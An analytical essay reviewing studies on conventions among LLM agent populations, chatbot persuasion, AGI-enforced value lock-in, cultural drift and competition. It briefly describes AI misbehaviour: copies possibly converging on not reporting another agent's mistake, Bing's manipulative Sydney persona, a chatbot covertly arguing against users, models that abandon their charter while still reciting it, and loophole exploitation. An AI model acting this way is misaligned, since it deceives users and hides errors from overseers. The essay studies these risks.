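AI agents can also develop shared habits when they interact repeatedly, rather than speaking once each as in a chain. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) adapted the experiment in which random pairs of people tried to give a face the same name, using groups of 24 copies of a single model. In each round, two copies chose from a list of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

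Groups settled on one letter with all four models tested, and with three of them this took about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents' choice of letter was not purely random, even when single agents had no preference. In a version of the experiment with only the letters Q and M, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first encounter, which is consistent with chance. By the third encounter, they chose it 56 per cent of the time. The preference came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had failed to match its partner with Q and then with M chose M next in 55 per cent of cases. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent that had failed with M and then with Q would have chosen Q equally often, but it did so in only 15 per cent of cases. Differences like this made M more common, so agents had more successes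 with M and more reason to repeat it.

The same could happen with a more important choice, such as whether to report another agent's mistake. A company that tested one copy of a model might find no preference, even if a thousand copies working together would nearly always settle on not reporting it. However, the experiment tested only choices between letters, and an agent has no reason of its own to resist the group's choice of letter.

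The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter. About a quarter of the group had been enough to overturn a convention among people, but among models the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter with no outside pressure. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and each group contained copies of only one model, so the figures are a poor guide to networks that mix current models.

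### Were the models repeating what they had read?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suspected that the models had learned from published research how such games turn out. They described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as a good strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation makes agents keep the last word that matched, which favours agreement from the start.

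Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the models treated the game as having only two players. If each agent had kept the first letter that matched, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group might never have agreed. Knowing how the game usually ends also wouldn't lead agents to give up an established letter when a minority pushed for another. This is a good answer on the tipping points and the shared preference for M, but it can't rule out that the models' training data influenced them in some way.

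Similar doubts apply to a large field. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is an audit of 576 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. The name comes from six requirements for studies that draw conclusions about people:

- *Profile*: the agents differ from one another.
- *Interaction*: they respond to what others do, and not to a summary from the researchers.
- *Memory*: they retain and digest what they learn.
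- *Minimal control*: the instructions don't dictate the result.
- *Unawareness*: the agents can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- *Realism*: researchers compare the results with data on real people, and not only with a theory.

About 91 per cent of the studies broke at least one of the six requirements, and only 14 met them all. Six leading models, given only the instructions, correctly identified the purpose of the experiment 65 per cent of the time. They also judged that about half of the instructions steered the agents towards a result, though their judgements agreed only moderately with those of human experts.

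The auditors then repeated five experiments with the faults removed. In one, on the spread of fake news, the original instructions had told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the story fell from 56 to 33 per cent. In another, agents had seemed to follow the rule that the enemy of a friend is an enemy. When they had to work out from conversation who was friends with whom, the share of groups that fitted the rule fell from 61 to 34 per cent. In a third, agents had passed a message along a chain fairly accurately because the instructions demanded accuracy, and its meaning drifted faster when those instructions were removed. In a fourth, the agents' tendency to follow the crowd weakened. Only the fifth result held up, with a few agents still ending up with far more friends than the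 rest.

By this standard, Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains have weaknesses too, since their agents were identical, had no memory and had to select what was important. But the audit is about claims about human society, and these researchers were studying how AI systems behave. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much if a model behaves a certain way because it was trained on texts about coordination games, since the AI agents that companies use will have been trained on them too. It matters more whether the instructions resemble those that companies use.

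### Sydney, spirals and a network for agents

Outside the laboratory, there are many striking stories but few measurements. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that two copies of the model, left to talk with no particular task, nearly always began to discuss consciousness. They then tended to exchange thanks and turn to spiritual themes. This pattern is well documented, but it isn't an example of an idea spreading. In Sperber's terms, it resembles contagious laughter more than a copied joke, because nothing passed from one conversation to the next. Each pair arrived at the theme independently, since they shared the same weights.

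People can carry a theme between conversations. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the blogger Adele Lopez collected online posts by people whose chatbots had taken on similar mystical personas, which often talked about spirals. Some users shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring the persona back in a new chat or in another company's model. A seed, like any other text that people copy, is a replicator. But we can't tell from a collection of posts how often a seed worked, or how many of these personas would have appeared without one.

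*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) gives an older example. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile, manipulative character called Sydney. Transcripts soon filled news stories and social media, where companies could collect them as training text, and researchers found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave the same way. Sahoo concludes that the AI training loop spread the character, rather than humans. The evidence doesn't support this, because users drew Sydney out, journalists published the transcripts, and researchers wrote the prompts. A model that plays Sydney on request may also have worked out the part from the prompt rather than learned it from the transcripts.

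Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents there discussed their memories and their owners, and some wrote scripture for a religion called Crustafarianism. The security firm Wiz soon reported that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that humans could post while posing as agents. This makes it hard to know whether a given post originated with a model or its owner.

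To show that a value had spread among agents, researchers would need to know which agents had read which posts and compare them with similar agents that hadn't read them. Adamic and colleagues came close to meeting the first requirement with their record of who had copied whom on Facebook.

### Do chatbots change what people think?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured beliefs directly in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

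Hidden influence through ordinary use was therefore very weak in this case, perhaps because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The larger figure shows that a chatbot can change minds when it argues for a position at length. But an opinion about one policy isn't a value. A person might come to favour a tax without caring more about equality.

The chatbot also argued against whatever each user believed. On a question that divides the public evenly, this would bring the two sides slightly closer together and leave the average where it was. A chatbot that leaned the same way with everybody would move the average, because even small shifts would add up.

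In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, people who read relayed arguments about the controversial speaker also supported the invitation about as much as those who read the originals, but they were less confident in their view and gave more weight to safety. They also thought the relayed text was much less fair to both sides, rating it 4.5 out of 7, compared with 6.5 for the original.

### Could AI take over the transmission of culture?

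Sahoo's concern extends beyond persuasion to *memetic capture*, which he defines as AI agents gradually displacing the ways people produce, choose, pass on and dispute ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't recognise what has happened. AI might make most of the stories and music that people enjoy and decide which of them reach each person, whereas the printing press only spread what people had written. AI might also replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe.

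Beliefs that ruin the communities that hold them have tended to disappear with those communities, as happened with the sect at Jonestown. This has limited the spread of harmful ideas. If AI systems produced and passed on ideas themselves, an idea could keep spreading without healthy people to carry it. But for now, people pay for these systems and can stop using them, so an idea that obviously harmed customers would still meet some resistance.

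Sahoo also argues that cultural capture makes itself hard to notice, because culture shapes what people want and therefore what they would count as a loss. This could be true, but then neither contentment nor alarm would be evidence of whether capture had happened. Sahoo suggests measuring human influence with a weighted average of four things: the share of popular works that people create, the share of curation decisions that people make, how much people talk to one another compared with how much they talk to AI, and how diverse AI output is. This index could fall a long way without any change in values. For example, a congregation that sang hymns written by a chatbot might hold the same creed as before.

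In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) is less certain about the direction of change. He treats culture as a network of linked beliefs and practices, much like a very large memeplex. Language models learn these links from text. They might preserve present norms by repeating them worldwide and producing text used to train later models. They might also combine existing ideas in new ways, or adapt so closely to each user that culture splits into small groups. Recommendation systems already do some of this. Many show people what similar users liked, which in effect determines whom people learn from.

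How chatbots affect people's values could depend a lot on how people learn. Suppose that 80 per cent of one community and 20 per cent of another hold value A, and the rest hold B. In each generation, one in ten of the views that learners encounter comes from a chatbot, which backs A half the time. If each learner copies one view at random, the gap between the communities shrinks by a tenth per generation, from 60 percentage points to 54 after one generation and about 29 after seven.

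If learners instead follow the majority of ten views, and misread each one 20 per cent of the time, as in Henrich and Boyd's model, the communities move apart despite sharing the same chatbot, and settle at about 94 and 6 per cent. But if the chatbot always backs A, A eventually wins in both communities. In the one where A began at 20 per cent, it takes about two dozen generations to reach half. So a consistent bias in one shared source can overcome local conformity that random noise from the same source can't.

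The chains of relays are the best evidence that models have such a bias, at least in tone and in how they present disagreement. The chains favoured moderate confidence, muted feeling and the strongest arguments, but not one political side. However, they contained a single model and no people. In real life, people add their own views, dispute what they read and choose between models from different companies, which could restore variety. A company could also train its model to present several views or to adopt the user's. A model that adopted the user's views would tend to preserve differences between groups.

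Cultures can also converge on some values without AI. Jansson cites research on why both liberals and conservatives in the United States have become more accepting of gay marriage and more opposed to hitting children. Arguments from care and fairness persuade both groups, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity persuade only conservatives. The positions that care and fairness support most strongly have gained the most ground. If models pass on the arguments that most people find persuasive, they may speed up a change already under way, and it would be hard to tell how much of it they caused.

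The World Values Survey found that countries' values were diverging. Its data end at about the time ChatGPT appeared, so they provide a rough baseline. If countries have begun to converge in later surveys, AI would be one possible cause among several. A better test would track the values of similar people for years, comparing those who use chatbots to different degrees or who use models with different leanings.

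## Could a set of values become permanent?

If AI narrowed the range of values people hold, later generations might still widen it again, but the philosopher William MacAskill worries that they could lose that chance. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he warned of *value lock-in*, a state in which one set of values stays dominant for a very long time, perhaps indefinitely. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may soon set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical blog post, identifies three contentious claims behind the comparison: that society is fairly plastic today, that people can shape its future values, and that early plasticity has historically tended to give way to rigidity.

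### Was the abolition of slavery inevitable?

MacAskill's main evidence that people can shape future values is the abolition of slavery. Societies in most parts of the world kept slaves for thousands of years, and hardly anyone called for slavery to end everywhere. In 1787 a small group in London formed a committee against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law ending slavery in most of the British Empire. MacAskill argues that slavery might never have ended without such campaigners.

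According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, much of the research behind this claim came from the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* (2006) asks why the British abolitionist movement began in the late 1780s rather than earlier. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown's broad answer is the American Revolution and its aftermath. The colonists had demanded liberty while owning slaves, and British people who mocked them for it could be accused of the same hypocrisy. Opposing the slave trade became a way to show that Britain deserved its reputation for freedom.

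Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) had instead tied abolition to changes in the British economy. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), nearly all historians since Williams have had to consider whether slavery was doomed anyway or would have lasted for generations without the abolitionists. It adds that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable, which is also MacAskill's view. The Dutch case supports this view too. The Netherlands was a rich trading country, but it never had a large abolition movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

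It is harder to show that slavery would have survived. Brown's research explains why a movement began when it did, but a movement that failed to start in 1787 might have started in 1830. Most other countries abolished slavery within about a century of Britain, but Britain put pressure on many of them, so they are hardly independent cases. MacAskill is more careful in remarks quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, where he calls abolition "at least arguably" contingent.

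MacAskill's book also says little about resistance by enslaved people. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, he says he is looking for the parts of the story that are hard to explain, and that the causes of slave resistance are not mysterious. But enslaved people would have resisted whatever happened in London, which makes it less likely that slavery would have survived. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, they rose up in 1791 and overthrew it. *What We Owe the Past* calls MacAskill's understanding of history "strangely naive" and determinist, even though his book stresses chance.

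Even if MacAskill is right about abolition, it is poor evidence that values can become permanent, because people had accepted slavery for thousands of years before it was abolished. He therefore needs a reason to expect the future to be different.

### Error correction

He takes his main reason from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Rulers who wanted their values to last have always faced three obstacles. They died, they couldn't determine what their successors would value, and they couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all three, because a computer can store a mind as data and correct errors in the data.

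Suppose a community keeps a value with a probability of 99 per cent in each generation. The chance that the value survives 100 generations is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Now suppose that there are three copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and that in every generation the majority restores any copy that differs. The value is lost only if at least two copies go wrong in the same generation. The chance of that is

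$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

so the value has about a 97 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. More copies help even more over longer periods.

| Copies | Chance of surviving 100 generations | Chance of surviving 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 97% | 74% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% |

Learners in Henrich and Boyd's model preserved a tradition in the same way, by following the majority of ten people. Both methods protect only against independent errors. Identical copies of an AI have the same blind spots, and an argument that persuades one of them will probably persuade them all. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance in each generation that a single event changes every copy, the values have an 88 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations with three copies, and no number of copies can raise that chance above about 90 per cent.

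### Why storing a text is not enough

The meaning of a text can change even when its words are preserved. The Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution has guaranteed "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that states could still segregate people by race, and in 1954 it ruled that segregated schools violated the same clause, whose wording had not changed.

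A text can also survive when nobody lives by it any more. MacAskill mentions the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III's crusade against them killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Scholars can still read a few Cathar writings.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing an AGI that can interpret a constitution along with the text itself. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant world power could do this. It would train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, and would make all police and military robots obey that AGI. The power would also store copies of the AGI's weights in several places. Working copies might change as they learned on the job, so the power would periodically reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares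 this to asking the ghosts of the American founders what they meant, instead of leaving the interpretation to the Supreme Court.

The original would still have to judge situations that its makers never imagined. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fit new situations badly, partly because advanced AI itself creates new situations. An AGI reloaded after 500 years could rule on the basis of what it knew when its makers stored it, or it could first learn about the new world, which might change its judgement. Enforcing a constitution to the letter could also defeat its purpose, much as AI systems exploit loopholes in poorly specified goals, a problem described in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026).

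These are good reasons to think that permanent values would serve people badly, but weaker reasons to think that such values would lose power, because a regime that nobody can remove can keep enforcing rules that no longer make sense. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event after which far fewer outcomes remain likely, so some things can still change after it. If only two sets of values could ever rule the world, and everyone knew that they would alternate for ever, that would also count as lock-in.

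A more immediate difficulty is training an AGI to hold the intended values. Hintze's exact copies of a model did not evolve, but exact copying also preserves any mistakes in the model's values. Questioning the model might not reveal these mistakes, since the models that abandoned their charter in Baines and colleagues' experiment could still recite it. So a ruler who checked an AGI only by questioning it could make permanent a set of values that nobody had chosen.

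### From ten years to for ever

MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin before anyone has the technology to make it permanent, through what he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the leaders of a world government can almost guarantee staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 years to secure 40, and so on.

Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of keeping power through each period, they have a 59 per cent chance of lasting through the first five, which add up to 310 years, and a 35 per cent chance of lasting through ten, or about 10,000 years. Their chance keeps falling towards zero as more periods pass. But if the risk halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever.

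The Forethought essay gives several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Rulers who didn't age would not need successors, and rulers who could design the next generation could choose what it valued. New technology would stop causing surprises once people had invented everything they could. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely, and MacAskill thinks this might be true of star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), add that AI might let countries make treaties that would stay in force even if both sides came to regret them.

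We can't tell from this how fast the risk would fall, and history mostly shows how easily rulers fail to make their values last. MacAskill cites Mary I of England, who burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, as evidence that people in power try to entrench their values. After she died in 1558, her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass within a year. MacAskill would answer that Mary could not live for centuries or design her successor. He is not certain that lock-in will happen, but he expects events in this century to resolve about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-term future will be.

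William MacAskill does not want to lock in present values. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says it would be best to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but that if it is coming anyway, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* points out that the moral progress he admires came only after the rise of free speech, religious tolerance and the rule of law. These institutions would have to survive attempts to abolish them, so even a permanently open society would need some values that didn't change.

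### Lock-in without a ruler

Values or beliefs might also get stuck without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations. An AI learns from everyone's beliefs and tells each person the result. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already includes what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

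Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group settles on a false belief if

$$(N - 1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 people, weights above 0.1 are enough to pass the threshold. If both are 0.11, everything already in the loop gains 21 per cent in weight each time it goes round, and after 20 rounds it counts about 45 times as much. Chance errors in the first few observations then outweigh all later evidence. If both are 0.09, the weight shrinks by 19 per cent each time, and the group eventually finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so the threshold is harder to reach in a large population than the formula implies.

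The researchers also had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. In each round, the agents consulted a supposed expert that was summarising the agents' own views. On one question, the agents started in two camps but held almost the same opinion after 200 rounds.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new models and stayed lower, but in some cases it increased over time. A new model can attract new users or new uses, and people who write about fewer things haven't necessarily changed their beliefs. The formal model has only one AI, and its users never talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues leave open how far fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people would counteract the loop.

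### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry, that modern societies can't keep good values. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers well enough for its speed. In his account, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease destroyed those with harmful customs, and neighbouring cultures replaced them. Since then, nation-states and a global elite have merged most of these cultures into one, while wealth and peace have let failing cultures survive. Meanwhile, activists change norms quickly, for reasons that have little to do with survival.

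Hanson thinks selection still works well on business methods and technology, because a firm can try a new method alone. It works badly on norms that people can't easily break by themselves, such as when to marry or how many children to have. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that people copy abstract values less accurately because they have to infer them from examples. Many people learn from the same films, songs and famous events, so their errors may not cancel out, as they might if everyone learned from different examples.

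Hanson says that differences in birth rates are the main selection pressure left. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, to take over in a few centuries. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America would grow to eight billion in a little under 300 years. This assumes that most of their children stay. If each couple has seven children, or three and a half per parent, the community nearly triples in a generation when 85 per cent of the children remain Amish, but shrinks when only a quarter do.

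*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view this is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. Hanson regrets the loss of liberal values and innovation, but people in the present culture can regret that without a theory of cultural evolution. He replies, in effect, that anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs to have descendants. That is true, but a custom that lowers the birth rate can still be good for the people who follow it, as with small families in Italy.

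*Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts much of Hanson's diagnosis but doubts his forecast. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas, but Charles Jones, who built one of them, says his own results are not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson think universities and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

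Some of Hanson's history is doubtful too. He says neighbours quickly replaced cultures that went wrong, but the estimate from New Guinea suggests this kind of selection takes centuries. The divergence in values in the World Values Survey is also hard to reconcile with a single world culture, unless that culture is confined to elites.

### Bostrom and the costs of competition

Hanson would like more competition between cultures, but in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competition could eliminate what makes life worth living. People enjoy music, humour, friendship and play partly because these things, or the tastes behind them, helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. They may not always help. If minds could run on computers and copy themselves, the most successful might be those that did nothing but work. In another of his scenarios, minds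 replace more and more of their own parts with specialised modules, until perhaps nobody conscious is left.

Suppose two equally large populations of digital workers earn 10 per cent a year on what they own. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a tenth of its earnings on music and friendship, so it grows by 9 per cent. After 100 years the second population has 29 per cent of the total, and after 500 years it has 1 per cent. The second population still grows as long as there is room for both. It disappears only if the first can take its resources or leave it no room to expand. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill suggests, the second population could keep whatever it had already settled.

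Bostrom's solution is a *singleton*, a world order with a single highest authority that can prevent threats to its power. It might be a democratic world government, and it could tax pure growth to subsidise the things people value. Individuals couldn't protect those things alone, because those who held back from pure growth would lose ground to those who didn't.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar problem. People can encourage helpful AI by rewarding it, but selection also acts on people and may remove that behaviour. This could happen, for example, if careful customers paid more for trustworthy systems while everyone else shared the benefit for free. Selection might also favour AI that does some good for people but not enough to stop their numbers from declining. In the model, that decline also makes it harder for AI to reproduce. Human control can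 produce helpful AI, but the helpfulness gradually erodes after control ends unless people keep rewarding it. The results show what could follow from the model's assumptions, not how likely it is.

### Three incompatible remedies

Lock-in leaves too little variation, cultural drift results from too little selection, and in Bostrom's future selection favours the wrong things. The three arguments assume different things about how accurately values are copied, how much competition there is and who is in charge.

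| Argument | Copying fidelity | Competition | Central control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned lock-in (MacAskill; Finnveden and colleagues) | Very high, with error correction | Too weak to displace those in power | Strong, in one world power or in several that can't conquer one another |
| Cultural drift (Hanson) | Too low to keep norms in place without selection | Weak between cultures | None that steers the culture as a whole |
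| Harmful competition (Bostrom) | High enough for successful traits to spread | Strong and lasting | None that can restrain competitors |

Drift and lock-in can both happen only when competition is weak. They differ mainly in how accurately values pass to the next generation, so a society that worried about drift could produce lock-in if it learned to design its children's values. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on young people not fully inheriting their elders' views. A society that designed its children's values would lose that source of change.

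Competition is harder to get right, because a singleton strong enough to stop the competition Bostrom describes could also lock in its own values. Hanson mentions dividing the world into many small, insular cultures, which would restore competition between them, though he thinks this would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation.

Several states and companies are competing to build advanced AI, and none can impose a constitution on the rest. This situation is closer to Bostrom's starting point than to MacAskill's. But MacAskill thinks that if AI began to improve itself very rapidly, even a small lead could soon give one country or alliance a decisive advantage over all others.
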